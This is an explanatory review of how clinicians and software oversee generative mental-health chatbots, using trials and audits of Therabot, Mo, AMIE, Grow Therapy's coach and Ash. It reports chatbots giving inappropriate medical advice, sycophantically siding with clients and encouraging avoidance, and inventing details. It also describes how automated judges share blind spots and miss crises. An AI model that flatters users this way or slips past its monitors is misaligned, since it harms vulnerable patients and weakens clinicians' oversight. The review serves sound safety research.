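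Randomisation prevents more motivated people from choosing the app over the alternative. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression, none of them in therapy. The trial assigned 322 to the Limbic Care app and 218 to a digital workbook with the same CBT curriculum. Over six weeks, the app group opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, about an hour in total compared with a quarter of an hour. Yet anxiety and depression improved by similar amounts in both groups. Anxiety fell more among people who used the app's "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explores a problem and recommends an exercise, but they chose to use these sessions, so motivation may again explain the difference.

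The trial doesn't refute the results from group therapy, because its participants had no therapist to set the exercises or ask how they had gone, and the app might work better alongside one. But the trial makes it harder to attribute the whole 21-point difference in recovery to the chatbot, since people used it much more than a workbook and felt no better for it.

### Who reads the conversation

Most evidence for guidance comes from programmes with fixed material, where the clinician can know everything the programme will tell the patient. In services like Bergen's, the clinician also reads what the patient writes in reply. With a chatbot, the clinician may be unable to know everything it will tell the patient, and may not read what the patient writes.

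| Programme | Clinician's contact with the patient | What reaches the clinician | Who or what monitors the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| eTreatment Bergen | Interviews, and written feedback at least weekly | Assignments, messages and progress | The therapist, who takes part in it |
| ieso programme | Assessment, reviews on request, final appointment | Worrying PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores, and concerns from coordinators | No routine reading by clinicians described |
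| Limbic Care with group therapy | Group sessions | Questionnaire scores, and what patients say in the group | Safety software and Limbic's research team |
| Limbic Care trial | None | Nothing | Safety software, which directs users in crisis to outside help |

Palmer and colleagues describe two ways a clinician could learn of a risk, through a questionnaire score or through something the participant told a coordinator. Staff logged adverse events and software faults after they came up in a call, email or review. This system would probably have missed a poor answer from the agent if the participant didn't notice or mention it. The danger was limited because clinicians had written most of what the agent could say.

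Limbic Care had no such limit, since GPT-4 wrote its replies. Habicht and colleagues describe the app as working under a trained clinician's supervision, but the therapist's role was to assign the exercises. They don't mention any way for therapists to read the chats. Software checked every conversation, and Limbic's research team monitored both the conversations and the software. So the people who could see a bad reply were not the ones treating the patient. Grow Therapy's coaching tool raises the same issue.

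Giving the therapists transcripts would not have solved this by itself. Each group had about 14 app users, who opened the app an average of 23 times each, or more than 300 times per group. Reading the record at two minutes per use would take over ten hours, for a course that usually has six group sessions.

Therapists can instead ask patients what they discussed with the chatbot, as they would ask about a worksheet. But this relies on the patient recognising a problem. Suppose a patient with panic attacks tells the chatbot that supermarkets frighten her, and it helps her arrange to have her shopping delivered. She has fewer attacks that week, her anxiety score falls, and she tells the group the app was helpful. In CBT for panic, she would normally practise going to the supermarket, but the therapist sees no sign that the chatbot has helped her avoid it.

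## Chatbots whose every message a clinician reads

A clinician who read the conversation about supermarkets would probably see that the chatbot was helping the patient avoid them. How much the clinician could do would depend on whether they read each message before the patient did, followed the conversation live and could interrupt, or read the messages after delivery.

| Procedure | Delay for the patient | Clinician's time | Harm it can still prevent |
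|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before delivery | Until a clinician has read and released the text | Reading and editing, at a time the clinician chooses | Any harm the clinician recognises in the text |
| Live watching | None | The whole length of every conversation, whenever the patient wants to talk | Whatever would follow from a bad reply, which the patient has seen but the clinician can correct at once |
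| Reading after delivery | None | Reading, plus calls or messages to correct mistakes | Harm that takes longer to develop than the clinician takes to read and respond |

Of the 21 generative mental health tools that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, only three had a person following everything the tool produced. Staff supervised all of Therabot's replies. Trained counsellors watched VCounselor, a Chinese counselling chatbot, in an experiment where each participant had one session. ExpandXR uses augmented reality headsets to show AI characters to first responders with post-traumatic stress disorder, while a therapist observes and can make the scene easier or stop it.

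Four others had lighter oversight. Human moderators for Clare and Emohaa monitored conversations and reviewed what software had flagged, Limbic's staff monitored Limbic Care, and the researchers behind ComPeer stayed in contact with participants. The review describes no tool that held each reply until a clinician approved it.

### The Therabot trial

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published their trial of Therabot in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. Therabot runs on language models that the team trained further on therapy dialogues, mostly in the style of CBT. According to a summary from the team's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the trial recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and some had more than one. The researchers randomly assigned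 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal of the Therabot trial, reports that after four weeks PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2. Therabot's advantage for anxiety, measured in Cohen's *d*, was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. For concerns about weight, it was 0.82 and 0.63. A *d* of 0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect.

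Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports the trial's best-known figure, a 51% reduction in depression symptoms. That figure compares users' scores before and after treatment. People on the waiting list also improved, by more than half as much, so the improvement attributable to Therabot is under four points on the PHQ-9.

About 95% of the Therabot group used it, averaging 260 messages and a little over six hours each. That comes to roughly 26,000 messages from about 100 people, and presumably a similar number of replies for the staff to read. Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes the readers as trained clinicians and researchers, so not every reader was a clinician. They read the replies after participants had received them, and if Therabot had written something inappropriate, the team contacted the participant to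 correct it.

A separate model scanned the conversations for signs of crisis. When it detected one, a flashing button offered the emergency number and two crisis lines, and a member of the care team phoned or texted the user. Therabot kept talking in the meantime, even if the user ignored the button and the calls. Jacobson told Hepburn that cutting off someone who was willing to talk could be worse. The detector also raised false alarms, for example when people mentioned thoughts of death but did not intend to act on them.

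The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate chatbot replies, such as medical advice. The team had screened out people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis before the trial began, but staff still had to respond to safety concerns during it.

Staff corrected 13 of about 26,000 replies, or one in 2,000, but Therabot's error rate was probably higher. In tests more than two years before the trial's publication, Jacobson's team found that over 90% of replies followed good therapeutic practice. Even if the version in the trial had reached 99%, about 260 replies would have fallen short. The 13 were probably the replies that staff thought bad enough to justify contacting someone, rather than all those that were unhelpful or a little too agreeable.

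The 15 safety interventions don't show how much reading every message adds, either. The crisis detector may have flagged some or all of those cases before anyone read the conversation. A service that kept the detector and the care team but stopped reading unflagged messages might have intervened in most of the same cases.

### A test of the chatbot and its staff together

Everyone who used Therabot in the trial had people reading its replies and ready to phone, so the trial can't show how well Therabot works, or how safe it is, without that supervision.

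The missing comparison matters more for safety than for symptoms. Staff made 28 recorded contacts in a group of 106, too few to explain much of an average difference of 3.5 points in depression. But supervision could also have helped indirectly. People may trust a chatbot more, or keep using it longer, if they know a professional is reading, much as patients in guided therapy seem to persist because they answer to a coach. Comparing the chatbot with a waiting list is probably a bigger problem for the symptom results. In the Limbic Care trial, where the comparison group had a digital workbook, the chatbot's users improved no more than that group did.

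The safety record depends heavily on the staff. If left uncorrected, any of the 13 bad replies might have done no harm or might have led someone to stop taking a medicine, and any of the 15 people in distress might have called a crisis line on their own. A later trial could find out more by running crisis detection for everyone and randomly varying how much of the rest of the conversation staff read.

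Heinz agrees with Jacobson that no generative tool is ready to treat patients unsupervised. He told Dartmouth that a study team must be able to intervene, "possibly right away". In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), he describes a patient who leaves a therapy session with an exposure exercise and has the chatbot as a guide. Therabot would then be part of blended therapy, and the therapist could ask how the exercise went.

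### Mo and the fifteen-minute limit

General medicine has tested stricter procedures than therapy has. The French insurer and health company Alan owns Mo, a medical chatbot that answers questions in an app where members could already message a doctor. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. In the trial reported in *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024), the doctor assigned to a conversation could also stop Mo at any point, after which it never resumed. If the doctor hid a message, the patient could no longer see it and the doctor had to take over. At the end, the doctor reviewed the whole conversation and wrote to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

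Over three weeks in autumn 2024, Mo completed 298 conversations. Of the 1,265 messages it sent, doctors rated 45 (3.6%) as poor and hid three. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation but judged none dangerous overall. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than those who had only a doctor (4.58 versus 4.42 out of 5), though patients rated only a fifth of conversations.

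Doctors had fifteen minutes to review each of Mo's messages, which is a long time in a chat. Mo usually replied within seconds, the median patient then took 1.1 minutes to answer, and Mo sent about four messages per conversation. A typical exchange could therefore end in five or six minutes, before the first message was due for review. Many doctors no doubt reviewed messages faster than required, but the doctor's compulsory message at the end may protect patients more than the ratings do, because someone who has received doubtful advice about a rash, for example, will usually hear from the doctor before acting on it.

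The same doctors supervised Mo and supplied the safety ratings, so a mistake they overlooked would not appear in the results. Five of the six authors work for Alan. Lizée and colleagues also leave open whether Mo saves doctors any work, since a doctor still had to read everything and write to every patient.

Mo's results provide little evidence about therapy. The system handed back 41% of incoming conversations as out of scope, including some about insurance and others in which the patient showed signs of mental distress, which Alan's rules reserve for humans. Mo's conversations also have a natural stopping point, because a medical question usually has an answer and the doctor can check in after it is given. Therapy chatbots lack such a point, and a Therabot user might write on 24 different days.

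### A physician on the video call

Clinicians supervised Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) live when it first talked to real patients in a clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 people with an urgent care appointment at a Boston practice chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. One of seven internal medicine specialists, with camera and microphone off, watched each conversation through the patient's shared screen on a video call.

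The physician had to interrupt for any of four reasons:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress caused by the conversation
- a risk of clinical harm from what AMIE had written
- the patient's own request to stop.

When the chat ended, the physician rejoined the call, answered questions and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made, so the patient left with accurate information and nobody had to contact them later with corrections.

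No physician stopped a conversation. Three times, a physician spoke to the patient about the content of the chat: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as 3%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints. Even so, it emerged during the chat that one patient wanted help with a mental health problem that the booking hadn't mentioned, and that patient left the study.

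This is the most expensive of the three procedures because it takes a physician at least as long as the conversation lasts. Older patients often needed more time, partly because they typed slowly. Some people needed help logging in and sharing their screens, and nobody could take part on a phone. The researchers call the arrangement resource intensive but consider it a possible gold standard for safety.

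They also point out that people may behave differently when they know a doctor is watching. Patients in the study, for instance, might have been less inclined to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. This could do more damage in therapy. Jacobson told Hepburn that Therabot's users felt they could let their guard down because it wouldn't judge them, and some of them might say less if they knew a clinician was reading. ExpandXR avoids most of these problems because the therapist is already in the session and uses the AI characters as a tool, but for the same reason it saves no therapist time.

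Services have even fewer ways to supervise a chatbot that speaks, because a clinician can't approve each sentence of a live conversation without making it unbearably slow. The clinician can only watch live or read a transcript afterwards. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) tested a later Google system that talks with patients by live voice and video, in 120 simulated consultations. The system came close to primary care physicians on several measures, including the quality of its management plans, but still had gaps in physical examination. The paper concludes that such systems are safest when a doctor, the patient and the AI work together.

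### Approving the diagnosis and plan

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) instructed another version of AMIE to ask about symptoms and medical history but to give no individual diagnosis or recommendation. A second model checked each message for such advice and could rewrite it up to three times if it found any. If a patient asked whether the problem might be cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities.

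AMIE then drafted a message to the patient and a clinical note with likely diagnoses and a plan. A physician read both alongside the full transcript, edited them, and either released the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. No physician had to be available during the chat, but the patient received a diagnosis only after a physician had reviewed the case.

In the test, actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians handled the same cases under the same restrictions as AMIE, and experienced physicians reviewed all the work without knowing its source. The reviewers released AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Across all groups, they thought about 40% of the sections needed a change that was likely to matter clinically. The most common changes included ordering further tests and sending the patient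 to more urgent care.

Reviewing a case took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a complete text consultation in an earlier study. That is a modest time saving, given that the system had already done the interview and written the notes. AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians' and took longer to check.

Review also improved quality less than the work involved would suggest. Independent physicians compared AMIE's list of diagnoses before and after the edits, and found that the edits had improved it in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. In 26 cases, the evaluators thought the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately. They rated the overall result as poor or worse in 20% of cases, a smaller share than for either group of clinicians.

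One possible reason is that AMIE's first choice of diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, so edits had more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. It may also have mattered that the reviewers had no training in this kind of work and, as they told interviewers, wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. They did consistently correct details that AMIE had invented or recalled incorrectly. In one note, AMIE left out pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Approval before delivery lets a clinician stop any harmful message they recognise, but they may not recognise every one, and reviewers' attention is a separate problem.

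### Why a therapy conversation has no final plan

Having a physician approve the plan works for diagnosis because most of the conversation only collects information. The part most likely to cause harm comes at the end, in a text short enough to check, and many patients can wait a few hours for it. The separation between collecting information and giving advice isn't perfect. AMIE asked about only 64% of the warning signs that the case writers had listed, although that was more than either group of clinicians did. It was also hard to say what counted as advice. When three people labelled an earlier set of AMIE's messages, they agreed on 80% of them.

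In therapy, patients receive treatment while they talk. A therapy chatbot under the same restrictions could ask what happened and how the patient felt. It could not question a frightening thought, suggest a breathing exercise or encourage someone to make a difficult phone call, because each of these is an intervention. By the time a clinician saw a summary, the patient would have had either no treatment or treatment that nobody approved.

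A service could instead hold every reply until a clinician approves it. But if each approval took five minutes, a patient would wait an hour and 40 minutes in total during a conversation with 20 replies. Therabot's use rose at times such as the middle of the night, when some people feel worst and few clinicians are on duty. Approval would suit the written feedback in guided therapy much better. A patient at eTreatment Bergen expects feedback about once a week, so a therapist could check an AI-written draft without the patient noticing a delay.

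Summaries also work less well for therapy than for diagnosis. A clinician can check a diagnostic note against a list of symptoms, and an omitted symptom is a clear error. A note on a therapy session might accurately record that the patient discussed an argument with her sister and felt calmer afterwards. It would not show that the chatbot had taken her side in every reply, as Grow Therapy's coaching tool tended to do.

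Some decisions in therapy resemble a medical plan, and a clinician could approve them in advance. They include which problem to work on, which feared situations to practise and in what order, and what the patient should do in a crisis. A plan for the patient with panic attacks would include going to the supermarket, and a clinician would object if it suggested home delivery instead. But a chatbot can depart from an approved plan in any later conversation, and the clinician will find out only if a person or software is still monitoring its messages.

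## Software that watches every conversation while clinicians review a sample

Grow Therapy leaves most of the monitoring of its coaching tool to software. The company's network has more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, and their clients had 352,649 conversations with the tool over ten months. Scult and colleagues describe three layers of oversight: limits and tests before release, a second model that checks messages during the conversation, and automated scoring afterwards that helps clinicians decide what to read.

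### Grow Therapy's three layers

Clinical psychologists wrote the tool's instructions. It can help clients practise skills from CBT and related therapies, but it must not diagnose, recommend medicines, change a treatment plan, guide anyone through trauma or handle a crisis. It refers clients to their therapist for those things. Each new version of the instructions must pass a set of simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine. A language model scores these tests against a rubric from the clinical team. Staff and an outside security firm also try to make the tool break its rules. A version that passes the simulated conversations then runs alongside the current one with real clients so the company can compare them.

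Every message from a client goes to two language models at once. One writes the coach's reply, and the other checks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the coach checks in with the client and suggests sources of support. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the tool off at any time. More than half of Grow's clinicians have at least one client who uses it, but Scult and colleagues don't report how often clinicians open a transcript.

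The safety model checks the client's messages for signs of danger, so a bad reply to a client who seems calm would not trigger it. If the patient with panic attacks told this coach that supermarkets frightened her, and it suggested home delivery, the conversation would continue, and only the third layer might catch the mistake.

A separate model scores every finished conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily). Psychologists and clinical social workers then read some of the conversations. They prioritize those in which the safety model intervened, and read a larger share of low-scoring and unusually long conversations than of others. They also read a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag. Clinicians and engineers meet regularly to turn the findings into changes to the tool.

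### What the clinicians found

Reviewers found that the safety model was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis resources, which could mean cutting off the conversation and displaying a suicide line. The company adjusted the thresholds. According to Scult and colleagues, unnecessary interruptions then fell and the model remained just as good at detecting real concerns, but they give no figures for either claim. The second claim is hard to establish from ordinary use, because a service can't tell whether its software is missing more crises unless it has another way to find the ones the software misses.

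The coach tended to side with clients partly because of its memory. As a client's account of the other person built up over many messages, the coach increasingly adopted it. The fix was a shorter memory, which presumably made the coach worse at recalling useful things.

The automated scoring already included a rating for sycophancy. In a mock conversation presented by Scult and colleagues, a coach encourages a client to drop a friend who has bipolar disorder and never asks about the friend's side. The scoring model rates this "unacceptable" for sycophancy, effectiveness and boundaries, but "good" for empathy and "acceptable" for conversation quality. A service that used only the quality rating to choose conversations for review might miss this one. Scult and colleagues credit human reviewers with noticing the pattern in real conversations, but don't say whether the automated sycophancy scores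 had already flagged it.

Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones, so the flags help them find more of the problems. Clinicians were less likely to find a low-scoring conversation poor when the safety model had also intervened in it, often because the intervention had already changed the conversation's course.

The paper leaves out much of what another service would need to know before copying the system. It doesn't report how many conversations clinicians read, how many hours this took, what share of true crises the safety model detects (its sensitivity), or whether clients got better. The closest measure it reports is a change in clients' language, which became more hopeful in 61.9% of conversations and more motivated in 64.9%. These figures come from automated scoring and have no comparison group, and a coach that took the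 client's side could well raise both. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises the company, and the fifth is collaborating with it on other research.

### Which conversations to read

A service can choose conversations for clinicians to review because software flagged them, because another factor makes problems more likely, or at random. Long conversations carry higher risk, and a recent high PHQ-9 score might also signal it. Reading flagged and higher-risk conversations uncovers more problems per hour than reading at random, but mostly the kinds that someone anticipated when designing the flags or choosing the risk factors. To estimate how many poor conversations the software has missed, clinicians need to read a random sample of those it did not flag.

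Suppose software flags 500 of 10,000 conversations. Clinicians read 100 of the flagged ones and 300 of the others, choosing at random within each group.

| | Conversations | Read by clinicians | Poor among those read | Estimated poor in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 300 | 15 (5%) | 475 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 35 | 575 |

Clinicians found 35 poor conversations among the 400 they read, or nearly 9%. This overstates the true rate, which is closer to 6%, because they read a much larger share of the flagged conversations than of the rest. A service can correct for this as long as it records how likely each conversation was to be chosen for review.

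In this example, as at Grow Therapy, poor quality is four times as common among flagged conversations as among unflagged ones. Yet the software flagged only 100 of an estimated 575 poor conversations, or about one in six. If it had flagged a fifth of all conversations and the fourfold difference had stayed the same, it would have flagged half of the poor ones. Scult and colleagues write that their flags capture "a substantial proportion" of quality concerns, but readers can't check this without knowing how many conversations the software flagged.

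Random samples are much less useful for rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* random conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, clinicians who read 300 conversations would have just under a 5% chance of finding no failures (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). If they find none, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but they can't rule out anything lower. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations read gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. In 352,649 conversations, a rate of 1% would mean about 3,500 failures.

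A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have happened about 35 times at Grow Therapy. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, clinicians would need to read about 30,000 random conversations. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours. This assumes they always recognise the failure. If they noticed it only four times out of five, they would need to read about 37,500 conversations.

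In practice, the numbers may be even worse. Conversations with the same client tend to resemble one another, so 300 conversations from 30 heavy users provide less information than 300 from 300 different people. Engineers might also replace the tool's instructions several times before clinicians had read 30,000 conversations, so a failure rate averaged over all the versions might not apply to the current one.

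### Slingshot AI's audit of 20,000 conversations

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, used a second detector to look for rare failures without having clinicians read every conversation. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Simulations* on 20,000 randomly chosen conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, with users who had agreed to share their data. During ordinary use, Ash's usual detector scans users' messages for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and displays crisis resources when it finds them. Ash can also offer such resources in its own replies. For the audit, a separate model checked each conversation four times for the same risks. Two psychologists then read the conversations that this model had flagged but the usual detector had not.

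| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the audit model | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the usual detector | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Real risk found | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm, and none involved suicide. In one, the only sign was the letters "SH" in the user's last message.

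This saves clinicians time, because they read 344 conversations instead of 20,000. But they read none of the 19,200 that the audit model did not flag, so Stamatis and colleagues call their failure rate a lower bound. If the psychologists had also read a random 300 of these unflagged conversations and found no failures, they could have set an upper limit of about 1%, or 192 conversations. The true number is probably much smaller, since a model had checked each conversation four times. How much smaller depends on how often the audit model and the usual detector miss the same things.

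The rule for selecting conversations was also stricter in December, when psychologists read only those the audit model had flagged in at least three of its four checks. In September, one flag was enough. Fewer borderline conversations reached the psychologists in December, which may partly explain why they found no failures.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, but they report how many conversations clinicians read, how the conversations were chosen and what the clinicians found. Scult and colleagues mostly omit these details. The six authors' audit was narrower, though, covering only suicide and self-harm, so it would not have revealed whether Ash takes users' sides in arguments.

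Other companies publish less. Lyra Health's *What AI With “Human-in-the-Loop” Means at Lyra* (2026) says that therapists review their clients' conversations with its AI and that software summarises the main themes for the therapists. It doesn't say how many conversations the therapists read in full or how often they find a problem.

### How well automated judges agree with clinicians

Both Grow Therapy and Slingshot AI use language models to judge conversations that other language models helped write. Researchers usually test such a judge by comparing its ratings with clinicians' ratings, but raw agreement rates can be misleading. If 90% of a chatbot's replies are fine, a judge that approves everything will agree with clinicians 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement. On both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

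Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of verdicts about whether a reply was harmful, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to assess chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. The judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of items, but most of those items concerned only whether a safety criterion applied to the conversation. When one did apply and the judge had to rate the chatbot's response, alpha was 0.66, based on just 58 ratings.

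*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports one of the better results. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, who all work for the mental health company Spring Health, had clinicians and four language models rate 90 simulated conversations, many with users at risk of suicide. Each model agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (alpha between 0.77 and 0.82, compared with 0.77). The models did less well on the most serious problems, each missing between 16 and 24 of the clinicians' 106 ratings of "high potential for harm". If a service used one of these models to choose what clinicians read, 15% to 23% of the most serious problems might never reach them.

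*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) reports a less favourable comparison, in which a model's safety judgments matched the clinician majority 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for an individual clinician's.

Judges can also score too high, especially on warmth. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared four older models with three people trained in psychiatry. The models rated empathy up to 0.82 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale. Their safety ratings also agreed poorly with the experts', but nearly all the responses scored well on safety, so there was little variation to compare. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) describes a judge that gave chatbots credit for stock expressions of sympathy and for exploring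 a user's concerns when the chatbots had not asked about them. A judge with these biases could easily rate a coach as empathetic because it always takes the client's side.

### Whether a judge shares the chatbot's blind spots

A judge built on a model similar to the chatbot's may overlook the same mistakes. There is good evidence that language models share errors, though most of it comes from outside mental health. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two answers to general test questions. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers estimated that the three judges together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. Using a judge from a different company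 didn't help much, since models from different developers shared errors about as often as models from the same one.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable or more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Voting does not reliably solve the problem either. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLM judges on replies to users with psychosis and found that their majority vote did no better than the best single judge (kappa 0.74 against 0.75).

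Still, a judge has an easier task than the chatbot. It can check a finished conversation against one criterion at a time, whereas the chatbot has to respond to a worried person while the conversation is still unfolding. In the study by Mock and colleagues, the judge rated chatbots, including others from its own model family, as failing to respond properly in about half of the cases in which a simulated teenager hinted at suicide. So a model can detect at least some mistakes that similar models make, provided its rubric covers them. The risk of missing a problem is greatest when the rubric leaves it out. Scult and colleagues don't name the models Grow Therapy uses, so readers can't tell how closely the coach and its judges are related.

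### When clinicians disagree with one another

Comparing a judge with clinicians is useful only if the clinicians agree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 AI responses on eight factors. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 usually considered the minimum. They disagreed most about responses to suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

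Other clinicians have agreed with each other much more when the questions were more specific. Those at Spring Health used a 30-item form, with items such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts. The psychologists who audited Ash only had to decide whether a conversation contained a risk and whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources, and they agreed in 97% of cases. Training and practice may also have helped. But specific questions can miss important problems. A coach could ask about suicidal thoughts, give the right phone number and still encourage a client to cut off a friend.

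A service therefore needs clinicians to answer specific questions and also to note anything else that worries them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted human ratings to measure a judge's accuracy and find errors that several judges share. The random sample can also provide these ratings, if clinicians rate each conversation without seeing the automated score. Mock and colleagues showed clinicians the judge's verdict only after they had recorded their own.

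## What gets escalated and whether anyone reaches the patient

Clinicians who review a sample of finished conversations can improve a tool for later users, but the review usually happens too late to help the person in the transcript. Escalation is meant to help that person directly. The tool or its monitor hands the case to a human, who contacts the patient, finds out how serious the problem is and acts on it. Companies often publish figures for the start of this process, such as the share of crises their software detects, but much less about whether anyone then spoke to the patient.

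### From trigger to closure

An escalation can start with a worrying answer on a questionnaire, a disclosure in the chat, a request for a human, or a request for something outside the tool's scope, such as advice about medication. Out-of-scope requests can be common, as they were with the medical chatbot Mo, but most can wait a few hours. Research on what happens after an alert has concentrated on suicide risk.

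*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) follows alerts through every step for Sona, a generative chatbot that people can talk to by voice or text. The threshold for an alert was low. Any answer above "not at all" on item 9 of the PHQ-9 triggered one, and in the second phase of the study, so did any conversation with evidence of suicidal thoughts, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to others.

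Sona had instructions to respond to such disclosures itself, and to ask directly about safety when several indirect signs, such as hopelessness and withdrawal from other people, appeared together. Older chatbots often failed to ask. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) found that therapists asked for more detail about twice as often as 2024 chatbots did.

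A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, read each transcript after the conversation ended and decided whether to alert the clinicians, so they couldn't learn of a disclosure while the patient was still talking. Glasner writes in *Building safety into mental health AI*, on the website of Sona's maker, Pelago, that Sona screens every conversation in real time. In the study, only the chatbot's own responses were screened in real time.

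Patients who triggered an alert on item 9 immediately saw a message with crisis lines and a notice that someone from the team would contact them. The clinicians received the alert in a shared messaging channel. The first to take the case marked it with an "eyes" emoji to let colleagues know, then phoned the patient. If nobody answered, the clinician emailed a list of crisis and mental health services and tried up to three more times over the next three days.

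Patients who answered went through the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Anyone who said yes to at least one was then asked whether they were having thoughts of killing themselves right now, and a yes to this fifth question made the case "acute". After any positive result, the clinician assessed the patient more fully and, if needed, helped them write a safety plan, which sets out what to do and whom to contact in a crisis. In an acute case, the clinician tried to keep the patient on the phone while a colleague called the patient's emergency contact. If they couldn't confirm that the patient was safe, they asked local services to visit.

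All participants received the PHQ-9 again after 30 days. The system kept prompting clinicians until they had documented the outcome of each alert, and they did so for all 365. An alert could therefore be fully documented and closed even if nobody had spoken to the patient.

### How many alerts are true

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. A clinician who receives an alert has a different concern, which is how likely the alert is to be real. The positive predictive value measures this as the share of alerts that are true cases. It depends on the detector and on how common true cases are:

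PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's detector on conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. The conversations came from *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers seven kinds of crisis, including domestic violence and child abuse. The detector flagged all 58 conversations with ongoing, active suicidal thoughts (100% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 safe conversations (99.4% specificity).

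Suppose a service uses such a detector on 100,000 conversations, and one in 1,000 contains a true case. The detector flags all 100 true cases and 0.65% of the other 99,900 conversations, or about 649. Only 100 of the 749 alerts, about 13%, are true.

| True cases | True alerts per 100,000 conversations | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 650 | 1.5% |
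| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 649 | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 644 | 61% |

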